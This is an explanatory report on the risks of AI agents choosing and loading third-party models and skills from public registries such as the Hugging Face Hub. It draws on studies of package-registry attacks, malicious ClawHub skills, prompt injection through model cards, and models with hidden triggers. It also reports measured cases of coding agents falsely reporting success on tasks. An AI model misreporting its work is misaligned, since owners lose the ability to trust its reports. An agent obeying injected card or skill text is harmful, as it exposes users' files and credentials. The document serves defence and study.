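# Risks when AI agents choose and load third-party models from public registries

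## Model registries, and what an agent does when it loads from one

A model registry is a public website where people publish trained AI models for others to download. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls it the primary global platform since 2019 for sharing open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the company behind the Hub for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, said in the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), that the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models.

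Until recently, a person chose which model to download by reading a few pages and perhaps asking a colleague. AI agents now make this choice too. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human input between steps. It can search the Hub, choose a model and run it, often on a machine that also holds private data and passwords. The risk depends largely on what the agent reads in the process and on whether anyone has checked that material.

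### What a repository holds, and who publishes it

Each published item is a repository. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes repositories as version-controlled folders built on Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to source code. The owner of a repository can therefore replace its files at any time without changing the repository's name.

A repository's main content is usually a checkpoint, a saved set of the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Some repositories instead hold an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger base model, which the user also needs. Configuration files describe the model's structure, and there is often a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. Models with an unusual design may also come with their own Python files. The model card is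 a page where the publisher describes what the model does, its test scores, its licence and, very often, how to load it.

Anyone with an account can publish on the Hugging Face Hub. The namespace, the part of a repository's name before the slash, may belong to Google or to someone who created an account that day. Automated scanners check the uploaded files, but no editor tries the model or verifies its model card before the page goes live, and there are too many uploads for people to review by hand. The Hub gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly 6,600 a day, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

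Most models on Hugging Face have few users. According to the site's summer survey, as reported by the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked only about 1,500 models to map the adoption of the leading open language models. Nearly all the other models on the site have had very few users who could notice a fault.

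### One request, from search to running model

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to sort ten thousand customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The agent works from the command line on the owner's laptop and decides that a small ready-made model would do the job.

An agent starts by searching the registry. Hugging Face's *Agents* page lists several ways to do this: the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools), installable packages of instructions known as skills, and a Python library. Each returns a list of repositories with names, dates, download counts and tags. Hugging Face generates the dates and counts. The publisher supplies the name and much of the rest, including the licence and the base model, and the agent has no evidence for those two beyond what the publisher states.

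The agent narrows the list by dropping models that are too large or meant for another task, and may then open the cards of the few that remain. The publisher writes each card, and nothing on the page lets the agent tell accurate test scores from invented ones.

The language model inside the agent then uses all this text to choose one repository and outputs its name, perhaps with a sentence of justification. A person sees that name only if the owner has set the agent to ask for approval, and may have little information to judge it by. In a sample conversation in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the agent searches and names some models with a word or so about each, the user asks how to use the top one, and the agent supplies a few lines of Python that load it.

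When downloading a model, the library turns the name into a set of files and takes the newest version unless the caller specifies another. The documentation's sample Python code gives only a name. Encryption and checksums give good assurance that the files on the laptop match those on the Hub, but not about who made the files or what they contain. An agent can at least preview the list of files before downloading them with Hugging Face's command-line program, `hf`.

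To load a model, the library reads the configuration, builds the model's structure in memory and fills in the weights. With some file formats and settings, loading also runs code the publisher wrote. The agent normally sees a success message or an error, and neither shows what else happened during loading.

Last, the model runs on the shop's reviews and returns labels, which the agent reads and writes up. The only check at this point is whatever test the agent or the owner chooses to run, which for a chore like this may be a glance at a dozen results. In the documentation's sample, one line of Python downloads and loads the model and the next line runs it, so a person watching the agent would have little chance to step in.

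### HuggingGPT and the origin of the method

The idea of letting a language model choose other models from the Hugging Face Hub dates from March 2023. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) connected ChatGPT to the Hub so that it could handle images and speech, which it could not process alone. ChatGPT split the user's request into tasks, assigned a published model to each, and wrote up the results after the models had run.

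The system couldn't fit every model's description into one prompt, so it first kept the models with the right task label, ranked them by downloads and passed the top few to ChatGPT. ChatGPT received each candidate's name, metadata and description, and had to return one name and a reason. The researchers explain in a footnote that they ranked by downloads because they thought downloads reflect a model's popularity and quality "to some extent". In one of their examples, the system ran three models from three different namespaces to describe a picture and count the objects in it.

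Human experts then graded the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, the model-selection stage had a passing rate of 93.89% and a rationality score of 84.29%, and 63.08% of requests succeeded. These grades measure whether the system worked and whether its choices suited the task, not whether the chosen models were safe to run. The paper lists weak planning, slowness, prompt length and erratic output as limitations, but not security. That omission is understandable for a research prototype that drew on the most popular models of its day. But agents that search the Hub today still choose models by their descriptions and download counts, and they often have command-line access, which HuggingGPT's ChatGPT did not.

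### How much agents use the Hub

Hugging Face began counting agents in April 2026. Its Python library, which the `hf` command-line tool also uses, detects coding agents by the environment variables they set and labels each request with the agent's name. Hugging Face published the first totals on 4 June in *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code had 39,500 users and 48.6 million requests, and OpenAI's Codex had 34,800 users and 36.4 million requests. Both averaged more than a thousand requests per user in about two months.

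Later figures come only as shares. In Hugging Face's public dataset *Agent Usage on the Hugging Face Hub*, Claude Code made 23.9% of labelled requests in June 2026, Codex made 19.8%, and agents that the library could not name made 37.7%. The monthly figures are rough. Between April and May, Claude Code's share fell from 67.8% to 6.4%, while the unnamed group's rose from 4.5% to 59.8%. Hugging Face warns that April reflects the rollout of the labels, and a shift that large looks more like a labelling fault than a change in use.

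If so, the June totals for the named agents may well be too low. Other gaps also lower the totals. The labels are self-declared and cover only traffic through the Python library, so an agent that contacts the Hub directly over the web goes uncounted. The counts also combine every kind of request, including listing models, uploading a dataset and fetching a checkpoint, so they don't show how often an agent loaded a model that it had picked itself.

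Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), wrote in April that most of the company's usage now came from agents. The published counts of agent users are small by comparison, with Claude Code and Codex together coming to less than half a percent of Huang's 18 million. Both can be true, since a few busy agents can send more requests than millions of occasional visitors, but without a figure for total traffic, Delangue's claim can't be checked. The counts do show that tens of thousands of people already use agents on the Hub.

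### Three ways a download can do harm

Hostile code is the most familiar danger. The publisher's code runs on the user's machine, typically during loading, and can do anything other malicious programs can, such as read files, copy passwords or install persistent malware. The model may still work flawlessly, which makes the user less likely to investigate.

A hostile model can do harm without such code, because its publisher has trained the weights to misbehave. Its files may be safe to open. The shop's classifier might mark every review of one brand as favourable, and a model that writes software might leave a security hole whenever a particular phrase appears in the request. The damage depends on what the user uses the model's output to decide.

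Choosing a model unsuited to the task is probably the most common of these problems, because it doesn't require an attacker. The sentiment model in Hugging Face's sample conversation was trained on English sentences from film reviews. If an agent gives it Dutch complaints about garden furniture, it will still label each one, often with high confidence, and many labels will be wrong.

A check against one of these harms may do nothing about another. A file format that cannot carry code blocks hostile code, but a model stored in that format can still be hostile. Proof that a respected laboratory published the files is weak evidence that the model suits Dutch furniture reviews. A good score on a sample of the shop's reviews is decent evidence that it does, but a model with a hidden trigger could get the same score.

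### What changes when an agent chooses

Many people also choose models without much care, taking the top search result and pasting in the loading code from its model card. But a person who takes a day to decide gives other users time to report a bad upload, while an agent may go from search to loading in under a minute.

Many copies of the same agent, given similar requests and the same ranking, will tend to pick the same repository, so a page that misleads one may mislead many. Hugging Face notes that agents also readily re-run a command after a timeout within a single task, and the company designed `hf` so that repeated operations are safe. This protects the user's repositories from accidental duplication, but it does not make a hostile file safer to load, and a second download without a fixed version may bring different files from the first.

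Hugging Face advises users to log in before they give an agent a task, which makes sense because much of the useful work needs an account. But the same login may allow the agent to upload and delete repositories, and hostile code on that machine may be able to use it too. The safeguards depend on some judgement by the agent. `hf` asks a person to confirm before it deletes a repository, but when an agent tries to delete one, the command fails with an error that includes the option for skipping confirmation. This stops the agent from hanging on a question it cannot answer, but a human is consulted only if the agent passes the question on.

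The owner also can't rely entirely on the agent's account of what it did. Hugging Face tested Claude Code and Codex on 18 tasks, such as uploading folders and deleting files, and compared their reports with the actual state of the Hub. With `hf`, Claude Code wrongly reported success in 2 of 163 runs and Codex in 3. Without it, the figures were 11 and 10. These rates are low, but success on these tasks is easy to verify. The tasks that Hugging Face describes did not include judging whether a repository deserved trust, where a false report of success would be much harder to spot.

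Agents differ from people most in how they read a model card. A person reads a sentence on the card as a stranger's claim, but a language model receives it in the same stream of text as its owner's request and may treat it as an instruction. This weakness is known as prompt injection. Agents also take in more of the registry's text than people do, because `hf` shortens its listings to fit a person's screen but gives an agent every tag in full.

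## What attacks on package and agent-skill registries show

Programmers were downloading code from public registries long before anyone downloaded models that way, and attackers began using those registries too. The two most popular are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Both work much like the Hugging Face Hub. Anyone with an email address can publish, nobody reviews a newcomer's first upload, and a short command fetches whatever is currently published under a given name. Installing a package can also run its publisher's code before the user has opened any of the files.

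### Look-alike and borrowed names

The simplest attack, typosquatting, is to publish a package under a misspelling of a popular name and wait for typing errors. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites Tschacher, who counted 45,334 installations of misspelt packages in two weeks across the Python, JavaScript and Ruby registries.

A misspelled package name can also persist in a project's requirements file, which tells an installer which packages the project needs. Every person or agent that sets up the project then repeats the error. In June 2026 Bagmar and Saraf found one misspelling of a popular Python package in more than 960 requirements files on GitHub, though this is a rough count that includes copies of the same project.

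In a dependency confusion attack, a stranger publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. If the company's installer checks both the public registry and the company's own server, it may install the stranger's package when that one has a higher version number, even if nobody mistyped the name. The security researcher Birsan disclosed the method in 2021, after using it to get into Apple, Microsoft and other companies.

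In December 2022 the same weakness affected AI developers. PyTorch, a library that many open models run on, relied on a component that existed only on PyTorch's own server. Someone put a package of the same name on PyPI, and it copied login keys and other secrets from the machines of people who ran the standard installation. PyTorch's maintainers warned everyone who had installed the nightly test build between 25 and 30 December. They then renamed the component and reserved the new name on PyPI. Other projects with privately hosted packages have to reserve their own names in the same way.

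### Hijacked accounts and the npm worm of 2025

Checking a package's name doesn't help if an attacker has the publisher's login. In September 2025, a developer gave their login to attackers after receiving an email that posed as a security alert from npm, according to the security firm Trend Micro. The attackers added malicious code to packages that developers already used and trusted. IMDA's *NPM supply chain attack*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, reports that the attack affected more than 700 packages with over 2.6 billion downloads a week. The download figure reflects the packages' popularity, and probably far fewer people received an infected version.

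Some of the malicious code stole cryptocurrency. The rest was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which researchers named Shai-Hulud. It searched each infected machine for credentials and posted the ones it stole in public GitHub repositories. It could also use a developer's npm login to publish infected versions of that developer's other packages, which spread the worm to the people who used them.

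Specialists noticed the npm outbreak quickly. The firm StepSecurity published a warning on 15 September, which is cited in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A day later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, a few of them from the security company CrowdStrike. By 23 September, CISA put the total at more than 500. Some of that rise may reflect packages that nobody had checked earlier, but early discovery didn't end the outbreak.

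TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* reports that the infected packages were removed after the attack. It also reports that npm moved to require developers who publish from their own machines to use two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.

### Package names that language models invent

Language models also introduce wrong names, because the code they write sometimes calls for a package that doesn't exist. Installation usually fails, but if an attacker has since registered the name, the installer downloads the attacker's code. This attack is known as slopsquatting.

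Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, took the package names from any installation commands, and asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names they collected, 19.7% were not in the Python or JavaScript registry. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

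Many of these errors recurred. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker would want to register the names that recur, because a name that a model produces once by chance will rarely lead anyone to the attacker's package.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Across 199,840 answers, between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, partly because they counted the correct module names of real packages as errors. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, now did about as well as the commercial ones. None of the five had a lower rate than the best model of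 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59%.

Small models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and four programming languages, and every model invented names. Of the Ruby packages that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model named, 49% did not exist. Larger versions of the same models had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower. Someone who runs an agent on a small local model therefore faces a higher risk than Churilov's figures suggest.

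All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Few attackers seem to have tried. Over about six months, 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) were registered. At least one of the 25 carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the files of most of the others. Cost probably doesn't explain the low number, since finding invented names on this scale takes about $1,160 in model fees.

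Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. In the main comparison, strangers registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. Groups that small could not reliably reveal an increase of less than roughly tenfold, so the result is only weak evidence that publication doesn't attract attackers.

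Models also still suggest at least 23 package names that belonged to malware the registries have since removed.

These studies examined what models write. An agent might do better because it can look up a name before installing anything, or worse because no person sees the name first. People do not always catch invented names, though. Spracklen and colleagues describe an earlier test by the researcher Lanyado in which developers downloaded a package published under an invented name and built it into other projects. None of this work includes an agent that installed a package whose name it had made up.

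### What coding agents catch and what they miss

Bagmar and Saraf tested agents that install packages. They planted wrong package names and sources in small Python projects, usually in the setup instructions, and asked each agent to set the project up. The request didn't mention security. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, such as Claude Code or Cursor. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the wrong name or source before installing.

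Added up over the nine combinations, the main results are as follows.

| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Wrong name that looks like an alternative spelling | 217 of 270 |
| Dependency confusion | 55 of 90 |
| Untrusted package server on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted server named only in the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
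| Untrusted package server on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 |
| Advice to install a package, given in an error message | 90 of 90 |

Agents were far better at noticing a bad name than a bad source, but they sometimes noticed the name too late. In the four tests that used a range of misspelt packages, agents installed the wrong one in 91 of 1,080 runs. They noticed the mistake afterwards in 68 of those 91 runs, when a hostile publisher's code would already have run.

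Every agent refused to install something merely because a failing program's error message suggested it, so the agents do not simply obey any instruction they read. But most accepted an unknown server when the project's own files named it. A model card looks much more like project documentation than like an error message, so the project-file results are probably the better guide to how an agent treats a card's loading instructions.

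The harness mattered as much as the model, so an owner can't tell from the model alone how careful an agent will be. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local server in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the internet server in none of 10 runs with Claude Code, but in all 10 with Copilot.

Agents choose flawed versions in ordinary work too. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) covers 117,062 changes to the packages that real projects use. Agents picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The difference is modest, and much smaller than the laboratory result might suggest, because most changes in real projects don't involve a trap.

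### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Agent skills can contain scripts as well as instructions. ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Snyk (2026), a security company, noted that in early 2026 publishing a skill there required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. An installed skill can access whatever the agent can, which may include files, email and saved passwords.

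Attackers began publishing malicious OpenClaw skills within weeks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found the first 230 or so between 27 January and 1 February. Typical examples posed as cryptocurrency tools or social media utilities and asked the user to first install another program, which stole passwords. The malware was on a different site, so the skill itself could be just a page of plausible documentation.

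Researchers then published counts that seem to contradict each other. The security company Koi (2026) examined every skill on ClawHub and later updated its total. Snyk combined skills from ClawHub and another site, skills.sh. Acronis grouped malicious skills by the accounts behind them. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* gives Acronis's figures.

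| Count | Skills examined | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 (Koi) | 2,857, early February | Malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign |
| 824 (Koi) | Over 10,700, mid-February | Malicious skills |
| 1,467 (Snyk) | 3,984, on 5 February | Skills with a security flaw of any severity |
| 534 (Snyk) | The same 3,984 | Skills with at least one critical flaw |
| 76 (Snyk) | The same 3,984 | Skills that human reviewers confirmed as malicious |
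| 575 (Acronis, via Cyber Security News) | No total given | Malicious skills from 13 accounts |

Most of the 1,467 skills in the largest count are not malicious, although Snyk calls them "malicious payloads" in its headline. The total includes skills whose author left a password in the text by mistake, and skills that fetch web pages, which could expose the agent to hostile instructions. These are real weaknesses, but they don't mean that the author intended harm.

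Snyk's count of 76 is probably too low, because it includes only what its reviewers had confirmed by hand. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, which is the better estimate of how much of ClawHub was malicious at the start of February. By the middle of the month, the number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to about 8% because the registry was growing even faster. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender of about 17% of the skills analysed in the first weeks.

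Adding these counts together would be misleading, because Acronis and Koi very likely counted many of the same skills. Two accounts published 533 of Acronis's 575 skills, and the larger one published 334, almost the same as the 335 in Koi's main campaign. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a still higher total for the campaign, but attributes it to only 12 accounts, one of which was responsible for 677. A few people with automated publishing tools could evidently fill a noticeable part of a young registry, so removing one account could halve the percentages.

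One publisher's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads and were among the most downloaded on the site, according to OpenSourceMalware. The number of resulting infections is unknown.

A stricter definition produced a much lower rate in other registries. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two sites that index skills on GitHub. Automated rules flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, and 762 behaved in ways that called for a closer look. After reading the code and logs, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. One actor had made more than half of the malicious skills.

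Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act could have escaped detection. Even so, the drop from 4,287 to 157 shows that a raw scanner count is a poor measure of the number of attacks. The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributes them to a few large campaigns that mostly reused methods from attacks on software packages. But two kinds of attack it describes depend on the victim being an agent. One skill attached itself to the start of every session, so the attacker's code kept running after the user had stopped using the skill. Others rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals. Deleting such a skill may not be enough to clean the agent that installed it. Similarly, Snyk found that 91% of the malicious skills it confirmed combined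 harmful code with text meant to manipulate the agent.

### Which defences have measured effects

Two-factor login is a reasonable defense against stolen passwords, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how many hijackings npm's requirement has prevented. How well it protects an account also depends on the method. An attacker can use a fake login page to collect a one-time code and enter it on the real site within seconds, whereas a hardware key tied to the real site's address resists this attack.

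When publication is tied to a build system, the registry accepts a new version only from a particular automated build of the project's source code. An attacker who breaks into a developer's laptop finds no publishing password there, but can still attack the build. Bagmar and Saraf describe such an attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision project with 8.9 million monthly downloads from PyPI. Attackers submitted what looked like a documentation change and used the project's own build process to release versions that mined cryptocurrency. Evidence of how often build-tied publishing prevents attacks is as scarce as it is for two-factor login.

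Waiting before installing new versions would probably have protected many people from the npm worm, whose infected versions were brand new. However, current advice to agents is often the opposite. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that makes coding agents use the latest version of every package, because agents tend to pick old versions from memory. It also quotes a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation that recommends preferring the latest stable release. An agent that strictly followed this advice would install an infected version in the hours before anyone noticed the infection.

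An agent can reconcile the two aims by taking the newest version that has been public for several days, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. The best number of days is a matter of judgement for now, because no study has measured it on agents.

Registries' naming rules stop attackers from registering some of the package names that models suggest. In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than a hundred names that all the tested models had invented. PyPI's existing rules, which block some names outright and treat certain spellings as equivalent, left 41 of them open to registration. On npm, four of the names that all the models invented began with a prefix belonging to an existing organisation, so no outsider could register them. npm also keeps placeholders under the names of some packages it removed for malware, and thirteen of the names the models suggested led to these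 placeholders instead of to an attacker's package.

The strongest evidence is for checks that run before installation. Bagmar and Saraf built an automatic check that looks at a package's name, source and version and can stop the installation, and they report that it closes most of the gap. Written reminders also helped, but only against the danger they mentioned, so unlike the automatic check, they depend on someone thinking of the right one. With OpenAI's models, instructions to be careful about sources raised detection of a hidden package server from 0% to as much as 93%, but didn't help with versions with known flaws. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it refused a flawed one in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

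Warnings that arrive after installation are less reliable. npm prints known vulnerabilities after it has written the files to disk. Claude Opus 4.8 passed this warning to the user in 20 of 20 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 1 of 20.

Registry screening catches some malicious uploads but misses many. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills in seven registries. The scanner flagged 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of those 400, 262 were in the three registries that already had security screening. The screening's success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many uploads it blocked, but an agent clearly can't treat a skill as safe just because it passed.

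### How far the comparison with models goes

Attacks that exploit names on package registries can also work on model registries. An agent that requests a model by name relies on that name belonging to the right publisher, and model registries also have look-alike and reused names. The Hugging Face Hub has one advantage over PyPI, which is that every model name starts with a namespace where strangers can't publish. If an agent invented a model name under a real company's namespace, the model would fail to load. An invented namespace is riskier because anyone could register it. The rates for invented package names may not apply to models, especially when an agent first searches the Hub and picks from a list of existing repositories.

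Almost all of the risk from stolen accounts also applies to model registries. A thief with the login of a respected laboratory could replace a model's files under the same trusted name. An attack could also, in principle, spread from one publisher to the next. The npm worm needed to run code on the victim's machine and use a login with permission to publish, and an agent that loads models while logged in to Hugging Face may provide both. A file that holds only weights can't spread an attack this way by itself, which is a good reason to prefer such files.

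The risk from automatic updates also applies to models, since a download from the Hub fetches the newest version by default. But waiting before installing a new version is likely to protect model users less than package users. A waiting period works because other people install the new version first and report problems, and most models on the Hub have so few users that a malicious one could stay there for a month without anyone examining it closely.

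Model weights are harder to inspect than the code in packages and skills. In the test with an untrusted server, Claude Opus 4.8 unpacked the suspicious package, read the code and explained that it would send away passwords. Koi found a back door in the middle of a skill's working code by similar means. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, because they are billions of numbers and a harmful change looks like any other. The quick discovery of the npm worm is therefore a poor guide to how long a model with hidden behaviour might go unnoticed. It is a better guide for the Python files that come with some models, which people and agents can read.

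Models usually have fewer nested dependencies than packages do. Installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to a study that Bagmar and Saraf cite, while a model may depend on a single base model or on none. But the software that loads a model is made of ordinary packages. The attacks on PyTorch and Ultralytics both reached people through that software, so choosing a model carefully gives no protection against such attacks.

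Harmful models are harder to repair than harmful packages. The maintainers of a harmful package can publish a clean version, which dependent projects receive with their next update. A model fine-tuned from a harmful base contains its own altered copy of the base's weights. Removing the base from the registry doesn't change the fine-tuned model, and its users may never learn where it came from.

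## Shortlisting: how far to rely on model cards, download counts and leaderboards

When an agent searches the Hugging Face Hub, it rejects most candidates after reading one line about each. The `hf` command-line tool gives an agent eight values for every repository: name, creation date, downloads, the library used to load it, likes, task, whether the repository is private, and a list of tags. In Hugging Face's example, the line for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows 21,156,913 downloads and 1,285 likes. Its 13 tags include the licence (Apache 2.0) and the base model that Alibaba fine-tuned to make it.

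Nothing in the line shows which values Hugging Face computed and which the publisher typed in.

### Who sets each field

The Hub takes the licence and the declared base model from metadata that the publisher writes at the top of the model card. The publisher usually supplies the task and library too, although the Hub can sometimes infer them from the files. The publisher can change any of this later.

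The Hub adds the dates, download counts and some technical tags, such as the region where it stores the files. The creation date is harder to fake than a description, but it gives only the age of the repository, and the files may have changed since. Likes require an account, which anyone can open.

An agent can check a few of these fields easily. The file list shows the format and size of the weights, and a wrong library tag will usually cause an error when the model loads. The licence is harder to check, because the publisher's right to offer it may depend on the terms of the base model and the training data. A declared base model is harder still to verify, because the agent has to download the weights and compare them with the base model's.

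### Gaps and mistakes in popular model cards

Even publishers who don't intend to mislead leave a lot out of their model cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) looked for well-documented models among the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 on the Hub, measured by likes and recent downloads. Nearly all had a card, but only 231 of the 926 English cards contained at least 1,000 words of description.

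The researchers then removed models derived from other models and kept one per organisation, which left 61. One researcher checked these by hand and removed another 13. Some were not models, including a guide to an image generator that had reached the top thousand. Others had a single card for a whole collection of models, or were entries the automatic filters should have removed.

The final 48 are among the best-documented models on the site, and many of their cards still lacked basic information.

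| Information | Cards without it, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Memory needed to load the model | 30 |
| A contact for the developer | 27 |
| How the developer prepared the training data | 20 |
| Uses the model is unsuited to | 19 |
| Licence | 14 |
| Test results | 14 |
| Which data the developer tested on | 11 |
| Which data the developer trained on | 3 |

Some of the 14 models with no licence on the card may state one in a tag or a separate file. But this is a favourable sample, and ordinary models probably have more gaps.

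A blank field in a model card does limited harm because the agent can see it and reject the model. A wrong entry is worse and much harder to count, since someone has to trace each claim back to a source. These counts therefore don't measure how often the stated licence or training data is wrong.

If the publisher of a fine-tuned model doesn't declare its base model, the fine-tuned model looks like an original. Toma and colleagues relied on these declarations to remove derived models, and noted that the base isn't clear from every card. An agent that filters the same way will let some fine-tuned models through. If the real base has a restrictive licence or a hidden fault, the shop owner unknowingly inherits it.

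Even when a model card includes test results, they need extra caution. Hugging Face's *Evaluate documentation* points out that the scores often come from the model's author, who wants the model to look good.

### Model cards written by language models

A publisher can have a language model write the model card. Toma and colleagues built and tested two tools for this, and their results give some idea of how far to trust the generated cards.

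The first tool, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template. It sends the card to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model with instructions to move the text around and add nothing. To check the results, the researchers broke each original card into claims, typically about 69, and one researcher compared the new card with that list by hand.

The median card kept 93.8% of its claims, but the worst kept only 47.9%. The tool tended to drop practical advice on how to use the model, among other things. Despite the instructions, it also added or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections, or about 10%.

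Most of these errors were vague and fairly harmless, such as a longer list of intended users than the publisher had given. But the tool also introduced errors that matter more to someone choosing a model, about who developed it in 8 of the 48 cards, its training data in 5 and its licence in 4. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that the developer had never made. The researchers consider such errors easy to correct, which is true for someone who has the original card, but an agent that finds only the tidied version can't make that comparison.

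Agents that summarise model cards for their owners probably have the same weakness, because the task is similar. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but even an accurate summary only restates the publisher's claims.

MCGenie, the second tool, writes a card from scratch. The researchers removed the existing cards from the same 48 repositories and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining text files, along with any paper about the model. They told it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where it had none.

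It often did so. The number of cards without a licence rose from 14 to 25, and the number without training data from 3 to 17. These gaps count in the tool's favour, because confident guesses would have been harder to notice.

By the researchers' measure, 26 of the 48 cards (54%) contained no factual errors, and each of the other 22 had one to three faulty sections out of about 34. The judges were also language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each section against the files it cited, and GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. Because Gemini was checking its own output and the researchers didn't verify the verdicts by hand, the 54% is best read as a rough estimate.

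The paper also reports that the generated cards scored about 0.9 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means nearly identical in meaning. This score is a poor measure of accuracy because a card can closely match the original's subject and wording but give the wrong dataset size. Some of the highest scores also went to sections that were nearly empty in both versions.

In about 60% of the errors, the tool misread a cited source, for example by getting the dataset size or a training setting wrong. About 23% were unsupported guesses, such as inferring the language specialisation of a Korean version of Llama 2 from its name.

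In a few cases the repository itself was inconsistent. The generated card for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 listed 80 audio frequency channels, which matches the accompanying paper, but the model's configuration file sets the number to 128. For the language model BLOOM, the vocabulary sizes in the paper and the configuration file differ by 200. A tool that copies from the wrong file will give an incorrect value and cite a real source for it.

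The model's paper affected the quality of a generated card more than any other input, while configuration files made little difference. All 48 models came from the thousand most popular on the Hub, where papers are common. For an obscure model with only weights and a configuration file, a language model has much less information, so it will either leave most of the card blank or guess.

### How one wrong number reaches several pages

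If a language model invents a test score and the publisher leaves it on the model card, other tools may copy it. Hugging Face employee nielsr used an automated request, *Add community evaluation results for SWE-BENCH_VERIFIED*, to copy a model's scores on a programming test from its card into the files that feed the Hub's leaderboards. nielsr asked the owner to review the scores before accepting them. An agent can do the same with a Hugging Face skill that extracts tables of results from model cards.

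Scores that publishers report on their model cards can also appear on leaderboards outside the Hub. *A Tool for Automatically Cataloguing and Selecting Pre-Trained Models and Datasets* (González, Cerezo and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that helps software engineers choose models. The site collects new models every day, and its leaderboard uses these self-reported scores. The researchers tested how well the site sorts models by task, with good results, but that test didn't cover whether the scores were true.

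Publishers of derived models spread the number further, because they often reuse text from the base model's card.

An agent could find the same score on a model's card, a leaderboard, a catalogue and the card of a derived model, and take the agreement as confirmation even though all four scores came from one unsupported claim. This sequence is possible but has not been documented, though each step is already routine. The best protection is to look for a record of the test itself, such as a log of the model's answers, and to give a score no extra weight for being repeated.

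### What a download count measures

Download counts on the Hub measure requests for files, but many people still treat them as a sign of quality. They look more objective than model cards because the publisher doesn't write them. HuggingGPT used them to rank models in 2023.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, by default a configuration file called `config.json`. A model may consist of dozens of files, so counting them all would greatly exaggerate the total. Someone can therefore add to the count by requesting `config.json` without fetching any of the model's weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the larger open models, that file is 1.8 kilobytes.

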